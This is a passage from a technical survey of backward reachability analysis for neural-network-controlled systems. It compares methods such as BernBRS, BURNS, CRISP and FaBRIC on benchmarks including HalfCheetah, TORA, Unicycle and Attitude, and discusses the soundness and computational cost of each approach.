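BernBRS did better, but its results depended strongly on how the networks were trained and their size. On CIFAR-10 images, with networks trained to limit their slopes, its inner set covered 65% of the true preimage at 100 neurons per layer and 48% at 500. With networks trained to have tight interval bounds, it covered 25% and 2%.

### Predicting falls of a simulated robot

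Albool and Shoukry tested control on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator with 17 state variables and 6 actions. They trained a controller with one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons and added a training term that rewarded tight bounds on its actions.

The robot fell eight times in 50 test runs, and Albool and Shoukry analysed five of the falls. The target was a forward pitch of at least 1 radian (about 57°) shortly after the robot first passed that angle. They asked which states up to 20 steps (one second) earlier lead to the target.

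The simulator has no single linear formula, so each step was linearised around the recorded path, and the resulting linear models were merged with the controller into one network. Each step adds two layers, one with the controller's neurons and one that limits the actions, and both also carry the 17 state variables. The 20-step network has 40 layers and 3,360 neurons. The neurons that carry the state are exactly linear, so they add no relaxation error.

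The analysis covered two boxes around the recorded state for each of five falls and each of 20 numbers of steps. The wide box allowed deviations such as 0.16 radians in pitch and 1.6 metres per second in forward speed. The thin box kept the same ranges for pitch, forward speed and pitch rate, but made all the others a quarter as wide. The 200 runs took 12.4 hours of GPU time in total.

States in the inner set are certified to fall, and states outside the outer set are certified not to reach the target pitch. Albool and Shoukry plot the share of boxes in each set against the number of steps, along with the true share of falling states, but don't report the numerical values. They checked 20,000 random states in each box and found none that contradicted a certificate.

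The baseline was CROWN with guided partitioning, run on the same merged networks. Each run used twice as many cells as the one before, and Albool and Shoukry counted the last run that finished within BernBRS's time. That run typically used only 57% of the available time, which put the baseline at a disadvantage. However, the next larger run did not overtake BernBRS on any of the 185 boxes where they could compare the two, and it raised the certified share of falling states by only 0.007 on average.

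Splitting several neurons at once contributed little to the advantage on HalfCheetah, since it happened in only 19 of the 200 runs. With 17 inputs, halving an input was nearly always the better choice and made up 99.6% of all splits. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP, because the published versions of both work only with ReLU networks. BernBRS also cannot check an existing ReLU controller. Someone would first have to train a Bernstein network to imitate the controller, and the guarantee would cover only that network.

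The HalfCheetah certificates apply to the linearised model, not to the simulator, where a foot touching the ground can change the motion abruptly. The linearised path stayed close to the recorded one for four of the five falls, but for the fifth it drifted away by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the thin box. Elsewhere in the boxes, some of the model's state values can grow to around a million, far beyond what the robot could reach.

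Albool and Shoukry used 4,000 random samples from each box to find states certified to fall, then replayed those states in MuJoCo. They do not report how many of the states led to a fall, so the study gives no measure of how well its certificates predict the simulated robot's behaviour.

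## States certain to reach the target

Inner approximations can prove that a loop reaches a goal or, if the target is an unsafe region, that failure is certain. They also show how far the failure extends around a failing state, whereas a single simulation can reveal only the state itself.

PREMAP and BernBRS find inner sets by treating the whole loop as one network. The methods in this section use the plant's equations directly.

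### Every control between the bounds

The method of Everett and colleagues differs from BReach-LP only in its last stage, which keeps the states from which every control between CROWN's bounds leads to the target.

For a linear plant and a box-shaped target, this last stage needs no solver. The next value of state variable k is

(A x + c)ₖ + sum over j of Bₖⱼ uⱼ.

The next value of state variable xₖ is largest when each control uⱼ equals its upper bound if the input matrix entry Bₖⱼ is positive and its lower bound if Bₖⱼ is negative. Swapping the bounds gives the smallest next value. Both control bounds are linear in x, so the largest and smallest next values are too. Requiring the largest to stay below the target's upper limit and the smallest to stay above its lower limit gives two linear inequalities. For n state variables, these 2n inequalities and the sides of the region where the control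 bounds hold describe a polytope of states that all lead to the target.

In the one-dimensional example, CROWN's bounds over [−2, 2] give the same inner set as the PREMAP calculation, [−2/7, 2/7], which covers 57% of the true set. Over the smaller region [−6/7, 6/7], the bounds are exact and the inner set equals the true set, [−0.5, 0.5].

An inner approximation allows more freedom than an outer one in choosing the region over which to bound the network's output. The proof uses the bounds only at states in the inner set, so the region can omit part of the true backward reachable set. An analyst could therefore run CROWN over a box around sampled states that reach the target, which would be unsound for an outer approximation.

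Loose bounds make an outer set larger but an inner set smaller, and they can make it vanish. With the wider control limits [−3, 3], the example gives:

| Region for CROWN | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | empty | [−1.54, 1.54] |
| [−1.54, 1.54] | [−0.40, 0.40] | [−0.70, 0.70] |
| [−0.70, 0.70] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

In the first row, the bounds allow next states across an interval of width 3. The target has width 2, so no state qualifies.

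Everett and colleagues computed sets of states certain to reach a goal for the double integrator. The goal was a position between 2.5 and 3 with a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. They divided the goal into a grid, computed a polytope of such states for each cell and took the union. With a 2 by 2 grid, some of the polytopes were empty, which left clear gaps in the union. Finer grids, up to 16 by 16, covered much more. Every state they sampled from the polytopes reached the goal in simulation.

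Splitting the target can also leave gaps between the inner sets. In the one-dimensional example, cutting the target [−1, 1] at zero gives the inner sets [−0.5, −0.2] and [0.2, 0.5]. From x = 0.1, the bounds allow next states between −0.17 and 0.2. These are all in the target, but neither half contains all of them, so the method leaves out 0.1.

To go back another step, the analyst uses the inner set, a polytope, as the new target. It is safe to replace the polytope with a box inside it, but not with a surrounding box like those concrete analysis uses for outer sets, because the corners of a surrounding box may contain states that miss the goal.

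### The nearest state that could miss

BURNS, which Sidrane and Tumova presented at a conference in June 2026, computes inner sets for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. It adapts an idea from the study of image classifiers, where researchers look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Every smaller change must leave the label as it is. For a set t steps before the goal, BURNS works as follows:

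1. Draw a state from the operating region, simulate t steps, and keep the state if it ends in the goal.
2. Encode t steps of the loop as a MILP, with the exact network and OVERT's bounds on the plant.
3. Find the state closest to the sample from which these constraints allow a path that ends outside the goal or on its edge.
4. Keep the ball around the sample with this distance as its radius.
5. Repeat for other samples and take the union of the balls.

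If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each ball is a box with equal sides. In the one-dimensional example, the nearest state to a sample at 0.2 that might miss the target is 0.5, so the ball is [−0.1, 0.5]. A sample at −0.3 gives [−0.5, −0.1]. Together, these two balls cover the whole true set.

The soundness proof is by contradiction. If some state inside the ball missed the goal, it would satisfy the constraints of the MILP, because OVERT's bounds allow every real path. It would also be closer to the sample than the solver's answer, which is impossible if the solver found the closest such state. The bounds also allow some paths that the real loop never takes, but these can only bring the nearest miss closer and shrink the ball.

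According to one lemma in the Sidrane and Tumova paper, replacing the plant with its bounds yields a subset of the true backward set. This is true if the computed set contains only states from which every path within the bounds reaches the goal, but not if it also contains states from which only some path does. The MILP searches for any path that misses the goal, so it uses the first definition and the conclusion holds.

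Loose plant bounds can reduce the radius to zero. For the earlier plant x² + u, with target [−1, 1] and operating region [0, 2], the real next state from x = 0.5 is 0.75, which is inside the target. But a single secant over [0, 2] bounds x² above by 2x, which allows a next state of 1.5, so the sample counts as a possible miss and the radius is zero. Over the outer approximation [0, 0.625], the secant is 0.625x and the ball around 0.5 is about [0.385, 0.615], which nearly reaches the true set's upper end at 0.618.

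The guarantee requires the solver to find the global minimum. If it stops early, only its proven lower limit on the distance is a safe radius. The region where OVERT's bounds hold must also be large enough, since the solver cannot find a path that leaves it. Sidrane and Tumova choose this region from simulations and adjust it if they discover it does not contain the backward sets.

They tested BURNS on a ground robot that moves in the plane at constant speed. A network with three layers of ten ReLUs chose its heading, and the analysis went back seven steps from a rectangular goal. They estimated the coverage from 10,000 random states per step:

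| Balls per step | Total time | Share of the seventh set covered | Share of all seven sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 34% | 59% |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 64% | 88% |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 80% | 94% |

To check a starting set, another MILP searches it for a state that lies outside every ball from all seven steps. If there is none, the robot reaches the goal from every state in the set, though the number of steps may vary. This check took less than 0.1 seconds. It certified one starting set with 15 or 25 balls per step, but not with five. It never certified a second starting set further from the goal, but this does not prove that the robot misses the goal from there.

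Each extra step adds another copy of the loop to the MILP, and the seventh step alone took more than half of the total time. Sidrane and Tumova propose hybrid-symbolic analysis to reach longer horizons.

### Proposing a box and checking it forward

Akinwande and colleagues find an inner set by proposing a candidate and then verifying it. They first compute an outer box with DRiPy and choose a smaller box inside it as the candidate. A forward analysis then computes an outer approximation of the states that the candidate leads to under every permitted disturbance. If that approximation lies inside the target, every state in the candidate must reach the target, so the candidate is a valid inner set regardless of how it was chosen.

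*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* had already outlined three ways to propose the box, under different names:

- SHARP scales the outer box towards its centre, by a separate factor for each state variable. A line search looks for the factors that give the largest volume, and runs a forward check on each box it tries.
- CRISP draws samples from the outer box, simulates them, and keeps those that reach the goal. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of these successes.
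- CLEAN uses the samples that miss the goal instead, and finds the largest box in the outer set that contains none of them.

CRISP and CLEAN run the forward check only after they have a candidate. If the check fails, the candidate becomes the new outer box and the search restarts, up to ten times in the experiments.

CRISP's optimisation problem is convex, whereas CLEAN's needs binary variables. For each failed sample, these variables select a coordinate in which the whole box lies to one side of that sample. Their number therefore grows with both the number of failed samples and the number of state variables.

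The earlier example with the next state |x| and the target [1, 2] shows why CLEAN can be worth this computation. The true set is [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2], and the outer box is [−2, 2]. SHARP can only produce boxes centred at 0, and a state that starts at 0 stays there, so none of these boxes passes the check. CRISP's successful samples come from both intervals, so their convex hull includes the gap between them. CLEAN can build its box around one interval, but the box extends to the nearest sampled failure, slightly past the interval's edge, so it has to be trimmed before it can pass.

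CRISP has the advantage when the true set is convex. The convex hull of the successful samples then lies entirely inside the true set, so only approximation error in the forward analysis can make the check fail. CLEAN's box can still extend outside the true set between the sampled failures.

To simplify both problems, Akinwande and colleagues maximise the sum of the box's half-widths instead of its volume. This can favour long, thin boxes. In two dimensions, half-widths of 2 and 0.01 have a larger sum than half-widths of 1 and 1, but give a box with a fiftieth of the area.

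### The comparison with BURNS

Akinwande and colleagues compared the four methods over five steps on the TORA, Unicycle and Attitude benchmarks. The results for the smallest controllers were:

| Plant | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA: time | 33 s | 6.6 s | 8.5 s | 6.8 s |
| TORA: volume | 0.000635 | 0.0000185 | 0.000382 | 0.0000024 |
| Unicycle: time | 606 s | 158 s | 137 s | 50 s |
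| Unicycle: volume | none | 0.0059 | 0.0194 | 0.0167 |
| Attitude: time | 558 s | 18,041 s | 5,297 s | 13,828 s |
| Attitude: volume | none | 0.00013 | 0.00069 | 0.00041 |

On TORA, BURNS found the largest sets, with 1.7 times CRISP's volume for the small and medium controllers and 1.2 times for the large one. On Unicycle, BURNS ran to completion but never returned a set with nonzero volume. The same happened with the small Attitude controller, and BURNS failed in other ways with the medium and large ones. The three new methods returned a certified set in every case. CRISP's set was the largest of the three except with the large Unicycle controller, where CLEAN's had almost twice the volume of CRISP's.

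These failures may not all come from the BURNS algorithm itself, because the team behind the competing methods reimplemented it from its paper. This version also needed a coarser plant approximation on Attitude to avoid timeouts. On Unicycle, the 606 seconds for the small controller are just over the 600-second limit for a single solver call. A solver that times out may not have proved that the nearest miss is any distance away, which leaves a radius of zero. Loose plant bounds would also leave a radius of zero, and the reported results do not show whether they or a timeout were the cause.

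Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difficulty on Attitude largely to sampling. BURNS draws its samples from the whole operating region, which has six dimensions and a volume of about 593,000. Even with 50 million samples spread uniformly across that region, a box the size of CRISP's would contain an average of only 0.06 samples. The new methods sample from DRiPy's much smaller outer box. BURNS could sample from that box too, which would be a fairer test of the nearest-miss idea.

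The certified sets are also small. The goal in the Attitude benchmark has a volume of 1, and CRISP's set has less than a thousandth of that. There is no estimate of the true sets, so it is unclear how much of this is due to approximation error. The DRiPy volumes given earlier can't serve as estimates because they are for these benchmarks' unsafe regions, not their goals.

### What counts as certified

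The BURNS paper proves that its balls are valid inner sets under the two conditions given above. A forward check also depends on a correct plant enclosure, a correct network encoding and valid solver bounds. Akinwande and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they describe their own sets as certified and those from BURNS as not certified, only assumed to be valid by construction.

The forward check starts from the candidate box and recomputes which states the loop can pass through, so it could expose a ball that was too large because the original region was too small. It would also catch many programming errors in the search. An analyst could also run this check on the balls from BURNS, although it may reject a valid ball if its own approximations are too loose.

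### Training a controller to follow backward sets

Backward sets can also guide controller training. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) starts with a planned path that reaches a goal and avoids obstacles. Around each state on this path, it computes a zonotope of states from which some permitted control leads into the next zonotope, whatever the disturbance. These zonotopes are inner approximations of backreachable sets, not of backprojection sets, because no network exists yet.

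The calculation replaces the nonlinear plant with a linear model around the path:

1. Shrink the next zonotope to leave room for the disturbance and the error of the linear model.
2. Find the states from which a permitted control leads into this smaller set, using the inverse of the matrix A in the linear model.
3. Keep a zonotope of these states that lies inside the operating region and outside the obstacles.

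Xu and colleagues then train a separate network for each time step. The loss measures how far the next state is from the centre of the next zonotope, scaled so that a value of 1 or less means the state stays inside that zonotope under any disturbance. Values above 1 also incur an exponential penalty. Each network learns from 70 states, with another 30 for validation. Most of these states come from near the zonotope's edge, where steering back to the path is hardest. The network's structure guarantees that it outputs the planned control when the state is exactly on the path.

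They tested this on a car model with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. Training took seven to nine minutes for each of three planned paths. In 1,000 simulated runs per path, the car always reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. On one path, they also enlarged the set of starting states by 10%, 20% and 30%, and the car did the same in all 1,000 runs at each size.

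The zonotopes guarantee that a suitable control exists at each step, but not that the network will output one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their controller therefore has no formal safety guarantee. They consider reachability tools impractical for checking the controller because tracking a path takes many steps.

Instead, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new run with earlier ones. Since all 1,000 test runs succeeded, the method gives at least a 99.9% probability that one more run drawn in the same way will succeed. This probability is an average over both the possible sets of 1,000 test runs and the new run, so it does not establish that this particular controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A controller that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The guarantee from an inner set would instead hold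 for every starting state in the set and every disturbance within the stated limits.

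## Forward and backward analysis compared and combined

The forward check that certifies candidate boxes is a small case of forward analysis, the more common way to analyse neural feedback loops. Forward analysis starts from the set I of permitted starting states and encloses every state the loop can reach from it. Let S₀ be I, and let Sₖ be an outer approximation of the states the loop can occupy after exactly k steps. The loop avoids an obstacle for N steps if none of the sets S₀ to S_N overlaps it. The loop is certain to be at the goal at step N if S_N lies inside the goal.

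Forward analysis needs only outer approximations for both tests, whereas backward analysis needs an outer approximation for the obstacle and an inner one for the goal. Forward analysis also avoids the circular problem that BReach-LP solves with the control limits, because each Sₖ is a bounded region that CROWN can use for the next step.

Manganaris and colleagues note that early forward tools often gave sets that were much too large. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to some tools assuming that the network could output its extreme values at every state. Their own tool, Reach-LP, keeps CROWN's linear bounds, which vary with the state. For a linear plant, this makes the largest next value of each state variable a linear function of the current state, so a formula gives its maximum over a box without a solver. Compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a slower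 kind of convex optimisation, Reach-LP with the starting set split into cells cut the excess size of the sets fivefold and took 150 times less computation. Everett and colleagues also tested Reach-LP on a plant with 270 state variables.

In the one-dimensional example, the starting set [1.2, 1.5] leads to [2.2, 2.5], then [3.2, 3.5], then [4.2, 4.5]. Both ReLUs are active throughout, so CROWN's bounds are exact. None of these sets overlaps the obstacle [−1, 1], but none is contained in an earlier one either, so extending the guarantee by a step requires computing another set, whereas one backward step covered every horizon. The forward sets are more useful if the target changes, because they also prove that the loop is in a goal at [4, 5] on the third step.

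### A robot that can pass on either side

Rober and colleagues compared forward and backward analysis in 2023 on a linear ground robot whose control sets its velocity, like the one in the DRIP test. They trained a network of the same size on 100,000 sampled positions to imitate a field of directions around an obstacle, the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

The first starting set was a square one unit wide with its centre at (−5, 1), entirely above the horizontal axis. All the trajectories passed above the obstacle and stayed close together. Reach-LP enclosed them in tight boxes and proved the loop safe.

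Rober and colleagues then moved the centre of the starting set down to (−5, 0). The network steers the robot above the obstacle from some starting states and below it from others. Each forward box must contain both groups, so it also covers the space between them, where the obstacle is. Reach-LP could not certify the loop, although no trajectory hits the obstacle.

The backward analysis used HyBReach-LP with 12 cells from guided partitioning. Because the controller pushes the robot away from the obstacle, the backward sets stayed close to the obstacle. None overlapped the starting set, which proved the loop safe. The backward analysis took 2.0 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward run that had failed.

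To check that HyBReach-LP does not certify every controller, Rober and colleagues also ran it on a deliberately faulty one, much as in their conference paper. The backward sets again reached the starting set, and the method correctly gave no certificate.

### Splitting the starting set

Forward analysis might still succeed if the analyst split the starting set in two, with one part for each route. Rober and colleagues say the split would have to exactly follow the learned decision boundary, the line between the states the network sends up and those it sends down. That boundary would be difficult to find in practice, because the training field changes direction at the horizontal axis but the trained network's boundary may bend or lie somewhat to one side of it.

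Even with a perfect split, convex sets may still intersect the obstacle. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from "up" to "down", and some states near the boundary get almost no push either way. In the training field, a robot exactly on the axis comes to rest at (−2, 0), one unit in front of the obstacle. If the network behaves similarly, states just above the boundary linger near that point while the rest of the upper group moves on. A convex set that contains both (−2, 0) and (2, 2) also contains (−0.5, 0.75), which is inside the obstacle.

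However, the split doesn't have to be perfect. Over a fixed number of steps, states that start in a small enough cell stay close together. If the loop is safe and every trajectory keeps some minimum distance from the obstacle, sufficiently small cells give forward boxes that avoid the obstacle. This may take many cells, especially near the boundary. Rober and colleagues don't say how many, so their experiment is strong evidence against enclosing both routes in one convex set but much weaker evidence against forward analysis with splitting.

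Another solution is to use non-convex sets. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, compute both forward and backward sets as hybrid zonotopes, which need not include the space between the two routes.

### Both directions without a network

In 2007, Mitchell compared forward and backward analysis for systems without neural networks. He distinguished eight constructs by three choices: whether the analysis runs forward or backward, whether arrival is at an exact time or at any time up to it, and whether the input makes the resulting set as large or as small as possible.

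The largest sets are appropriate when the input is a disturbance that might take its worst-case values. For all four of them, the system is then safe exactly when the sets computed from one end do not overlap the set at the other end. The same applies to a trained network, because the network fixes the control and only the disturbance remains free. If the sets were exact, forward and backward analysis would therefore always give the same answer about a neural feedback loop. In practice they differ because of approximation error and computing time.

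The answer changes if the input is a control that someone can still choose. We then need to check whether every starting state has some control that keeps the system safe, and only the backward set for arrival at any time always gives the correct result.

In Mitchell's example, a point moves right at one unit per second while the controller chooses a vertical speed between −1 and 1. The starting set extends from 0 to 2 horizontally and the unsafe target from 5 to 7. Both are centred on the horizontal axis, and each is either 4 or 8 units high.

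| Starting set and target | Forward set reaches right to | Backward set reaches left to | Really safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high, 4 high | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 8 high, 4 high | 6 | 3 | yes |
| 4 high, 8 high | 4 | 1 | no |

The backward set contains the states from which every control leads to the target. It adds a triangle in front of the target, half as long as the target is high. With the lower target, the triangle stops at 3 and does not overlap the starting set. Even from the point (2, 0), the controller has three seconds to climb the two units needed to clear the target. With the higher target, the controller would need to climb four units in those three seconds, so the triangle correctly extends into the starting set.

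The corresponding forward set contains each state that, for every control, the system can reach from some starting state. Its triangle depends on the height of the starting set. In the second row it extends into the target, which begins at 5, and causes a false alarm. In the third row it stops short of the target, so a real danger goes undetected. These errors arise because the forward definition fixes the control before the starting state, whereas a real controller can base its control on where the system started.

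A backward set for one exact arrival time can also miss states that reach the target earlier. If the arrival time is late enough, the control may have already driven the system through the target and out the other side, so the set excludes the starting state. The set for arrival at any time up to the limit includes it.

### When errors grow

Mitchell also found that backward analysis is unstable in contracting systems, where nearby trajectories get closer together over time. Small errors therefore shrink in a forward calculation and grow in a backward one. Reversing the equations and running a forward algorithm on them does not help, because the instability comes from the set being computed, not from the algorithm.

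His example is a toggle circuit, an electronic component whose output has twice the period of its input. This behaviour lets engineers chain such circuits into a counter, and forward analysis had already proved it. The circuit's dynamics contract so strongly that errors in a backward calculation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within one short simulation.

The one-dimensional neural example behaves the opposite way. The loop doubles small states, so an error of 0.1 at the edge of a set near zero becomes 0.2 one step forward but only 0.05 one step back. Controllers that push a system away from an obstacle often spread trajectories apart near it, which favours backward analysis there. Forward analysis is better suited to a controller that settles the system at a goal, because it draws trajectories together.

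Backward analysis can be fast when the system has no neural network. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) gives algorithms that compute inner and outer approximations in time that grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Backward analysis of neural loops takes much more computation, which makes it attractive to go back only a short way.

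### Working from both ends

A path from the starting set into an obstacle must lie in both a forward set and a backward set at every step. An analysis can therefore discard states that lie in only one of them and bound the network again over the smaller remaining region. *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems by Combining Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two directions, and Akinwande and colleagues describe its method as domain refinement for loops with linear plants.

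FaBRIC covers nonlinear plants and combines forward and backward analysis. For a horizon of N = F + B steps, it computes reachable sets forward F steps from the starting set and backward B steps from the target, then compares the two resulting sets at step F.

The earlier example of a plant that rotates the state by 45° at every step shows how this can reduce error. Suppose the starting set and the obstacle are both squares one unit wide, and the analysis puts a new box around the set after every step. After eight forward steps, the box is 16 units wide and overlaps the obstacle unless their centres are at least 8.5 units apart in some coordinate. Taking four steps forward from the starting set and four backward from the obstacle gives two boxes that are each 4 units wide, so a distance of 4 units is enough to rule out a collision at step eight.

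### Conditions for the goal and the obstacle

FaBRIC proves that the loop reaches a goal by showing that S_F lies entirely inside J, an inner approximation of the states that are guaranteed to be in the goal B steps later.

The proof takes any starting state and any permitted disturbances. After F steps, the state lies in S_F, because S_F is an outer approximation. It therefore also lies in J. From every state in J, the loop is in the goal B steps later whatever the disturbances, so it is in the goal at step N.

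For an obstacle A, let Eₖ be an outer approximation of the states that may enter A exactly k steps later. FaBRIC checks two conditions:

- None of the forward sets S₀ to S_F overlaps A.
- S_F does not overlap any of the backward sets E₁ to E_B.

Suppose both conditions hold but some path enters A at step j, with j no greater than N. If j is at most F, the state at step j lies in both Sⱼ and A, which contradicts the first condition. If j is greater than F, the state at step F lies in S_F. The path enters A after another j − F steps, so that state also lies in the backward set E for j − F steps, which contradicts the second condition. Therefore no such path exists.

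Both backward calculations cover only the operating region, so the argument against late collisions also requires the loop to stay in that region from step F onward. A purely backward proof has a stricter requirement, that the loop stay in the region from the start. The difference matters for the Unicycle benchmark, where the car's initial speed is outside the stated operating region. A combined proof can still work there if the car has slowed down enough by step F.

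*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, the short paper that preceded FaBRIC, used the "must" definition for obstacles as well as goals. The FaBRIC paper corrects this. The earlier paper's outer box would still have contained every state that may reach the obstacle, because its optimisation problem already let the solver choose any permitted disturbance.

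### Running times on three plants

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with OvertPoly, their earlier forward tool, on the same three benchmarks as before. FaBRIC uses OvertPoly's method for the forward steps, DRiPy for the obstacle's backward sets and CRISP for the goal's backward sets.

They expected a backward step to require more computation than a forward one, so they ran at least three quarters of each horizon forward. TORA had 15 forward and 5 backward steps, Unicycle 47 and 3, and Attitude 8 and 2. The times in seconds were:

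| Plant and controller size | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, obstacle | FaBRIC, sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
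| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On TORA, forward analysis takes only two or three seconds, and the added backward analysis makes FaBRIC about three to five times slower for each property. On Unicycle, FaBRIC is 4.4 to 7.6 times faster for each property, with the largest speedup on the largest controller. These speedups are surprisingly large given that FaBRIC replaces only three of 50 forward steps. A likely explanation is that MILPs can become much harder with each step they include, so the last few forward steps may take most of the time.

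On Attitude, FaBRIC is about 1.7 times faster for the obstacle property but 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for the goal property. Finding an inner set takes longer because CRISP has to check each candidate box with another forward analysis.

The comparison is less favourable to FaBRIC when both properties must be checked, because one forward run gives sets that can prove both, while FaBRIC needs separate backward runs for the obstacle and the goal. When the two backward times are added, FaBRIC is still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than forward analysis on Unicycle, but it takes about twice as long on Attitude and roughly eight times as long on TORA.

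These sums somewhat overstate the time needed, because both properties use the same number of forward steps from the same starting set, and a tool could compute those steps once and reuse them. The total would still be at least as long as the slower of the two runs, so on Unicycle FaBRIC could be at most about 4.4 times as fast as forward analysis for the two smaller controllers and 7.2 times as fast for the largest. On TORA and Attitude, the goal run alone takes longer than forward analysis, so sharing the forward steps could not make FaBRIC faster for both properties together.

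The baseline also limits how far these ratios apply. OvertPoly solves MILPs, which gives precise sets but takes a lot of computation. The experiment does not include other forward tools, which pass simpler sets through the plant and the network and usually scale better, with some loss of precision. Akinwande and colleagues chose the numbers of forward and backward steps by hand, so a different split might change the result on any of the three plants. They leave an automatic choice for future work.

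## How cost grows and what the guarantee assumes

Some methods must solve a great many easy problems, while others must solve a few that can become very hard.

### Counting linear programs

HyBReach-LP solves two LPs for each state variable, in every cell and at every step. For n state variables, r cells and τ steps, Rober and colleagues put the total at 2·n·r·τ. Their quadrotor has six state variables, and they ran the analysis over six steps:

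| | Uniform grid | Guided partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per step | 15,625 | 750 |
| LPs for one step | 187,500 | 9,000 |
| LPs for six steps | 1,125,000 | 54,000 |

LP skipping reduces these numbers, but the formula omits some work. The box around the backreachable set takes another 2n LPs per step, or 12 for the quadrotor. Guided partitioning also checks each new cell, and going from one cell to 750 takes 749 splits and up to 1,498 checks. The total for one step is then about 10,500 LPs, an eighteenth of the grid's total. The measured speed-up was 49 times, so the number of LPs does not fully predict the runtime.

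A grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With five intervals per variable, a grid over 12 variables would have 244 million cells and need 5.9 billion LPs per step. Guided partitioning instead uses a budget that the user chooses, but a given budget may not be large enough for a proof.

The symbolic LPs also get larger further back in time, but only mildly. For the quadrotor, which has three controls, an LP has 9 unknowns at the first step and 54 at the sixth.

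### Counting on/off variables

If N ReLUs can change sign and the plant's bounds need D binary variables, a symbolic MILP over s steps has about s(N + D) binary variables.

The nonlinear ground robot's controller has 30 ReLUs. BReach-MILP solved eight MILPs per step, or 72 over nine steps. Half of them left out the network, and the others used at most 30 binary variables to encode it. A single symbolic problem over all nine steps could need 270 binary variables, which would raise the number of on/off combinations from about a billion to about 10⁸¹.

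Domain refinement multiplies the number of problems instead. On the six-variable Attitude benchmark, DRiPy solves 12 MILPs per pass, so ten passes require 120 MILPs. With a limit of 900 seconds each, these could take up to 30 hours, but the refined runs finished in 10 to 20 minutes.

For hybrid zonotopes, Zhang and colleagues give exact growth formulas. Each neuron adds one binary generator, six continuous generators and five equations per step. A controller with ten neurons therefore adds:

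| | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary generators | 10 | 50 |
| Continuous generators | 60 | 300 |
| Equations | 50 | 250 |

The plant adds one equation per state variable at each step, and the operating region and target add generators. If there are two state variables and both sets are boxes, the five-step set has 50 binary generators, 312 continuous generators and 260 equations. The group's later, more compact form still needs one binary generator per neuron, but only four continuous generators and two equations.

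### Why solvers rarely try every combination

The exponential worst case, 2ᵏ combinations for k binary variables, applies to MILPs and to questions about hybrid zonotopes alike.

In the double-integrator test by Zhang and colleagues, the controller had 15 neurons, and the control limits added two more. The five-step set therefore had 85 binary generators, which allow about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations. The solver finished all five safety tests in 0.56 seconds, far less time than checking every combination would take.

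One reason is that most combinations of ReLU states contradict each other. With only two state variables, the boundaries where ReLUs switch cut the plane into far fewer regions than there are combinations. The pendulum's fifth set, for example, has 31 possible combinations. LP bounds let the solver discard many of the remaining cases, and a smaller region leaves fewer ReLUs to branch on.

The number of binary variables can be a poor predictor of running time. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, refined DRiPy took 6.7 seconds on the largest TORA controller, which had 600 ReLUs, or up to 3,000 binary variables over five steps. It took 1,166 seconds on the smallest controller for Attitude, a system with far more nonlinear dynamics, even though that controller had only 96 ReLUs, or up to 480 binary variables.

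Akinwande and colleagues write in *Closing the Loop* that MILPs do not scale to large networks. Verifiers that analyze networks in isolation handle larger networks by combining branch-and-bound with CROWN-like bounds on GPUs. This combination needs an extra step because fixing a ReLU as on or off does not automatically restrict the states that the bounds cover.

Suppose the second ReLU in the one-dimensional example is off. The upper bound on the next state is then 1.75x + 0.5, which can be as large as 4 over [−2, 2]. But this ReLU is off only where x ≤ 1, and the bound is at most 2.25 there. A method called β-CROWN uses this constraint by adding β(1 − x) to the bound, with β ≥ 0. The extra term is never negative where the ReLU is off, so the bound stays valid. Setting β = 1.75 lowers the bound's maximum from 4 to 2.25.

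### The main methods side by side

The last column gives the loop with the most state variables for which each method returned a backward set, with the number of variables in brackets.

| Method | Plant | Network | Shape of set | Type | Largest loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyBReach-LP | linear | any that CROWN can bound | box | outer | quadrotor (6) |
| DRIP | linear | any that CROWN can bound | polytope | outer | double integrator (2) |
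| INVPROP | linear | ReLU | polytope or union of polytopes | outer | quadrotor (6) |
| BReach-MILP, HyBReach-MILP | nonlinear | piecewise linear | box | outer | Attitude (6) |
| DRiPy | nonlinear | ReLU | box | outer | Attitude (6) |
| Hybrid zonotopes | linear | ReLU | union of polytopes | exact | double integrator (2) |
| Hybrid zonotopes with envelopes | nonlinear | ReLU or tanh | union of polytopes | outer | Duffing oscillator (2) |
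| Hybrid zonotopes for networks with memory | recurrent ReLU model | recurrent ReLU | union of polytopes | exact or outer | two carts (4) |
| RPM | ReLU model | ReLU | union of polytopes | exact | pendulum (2) |
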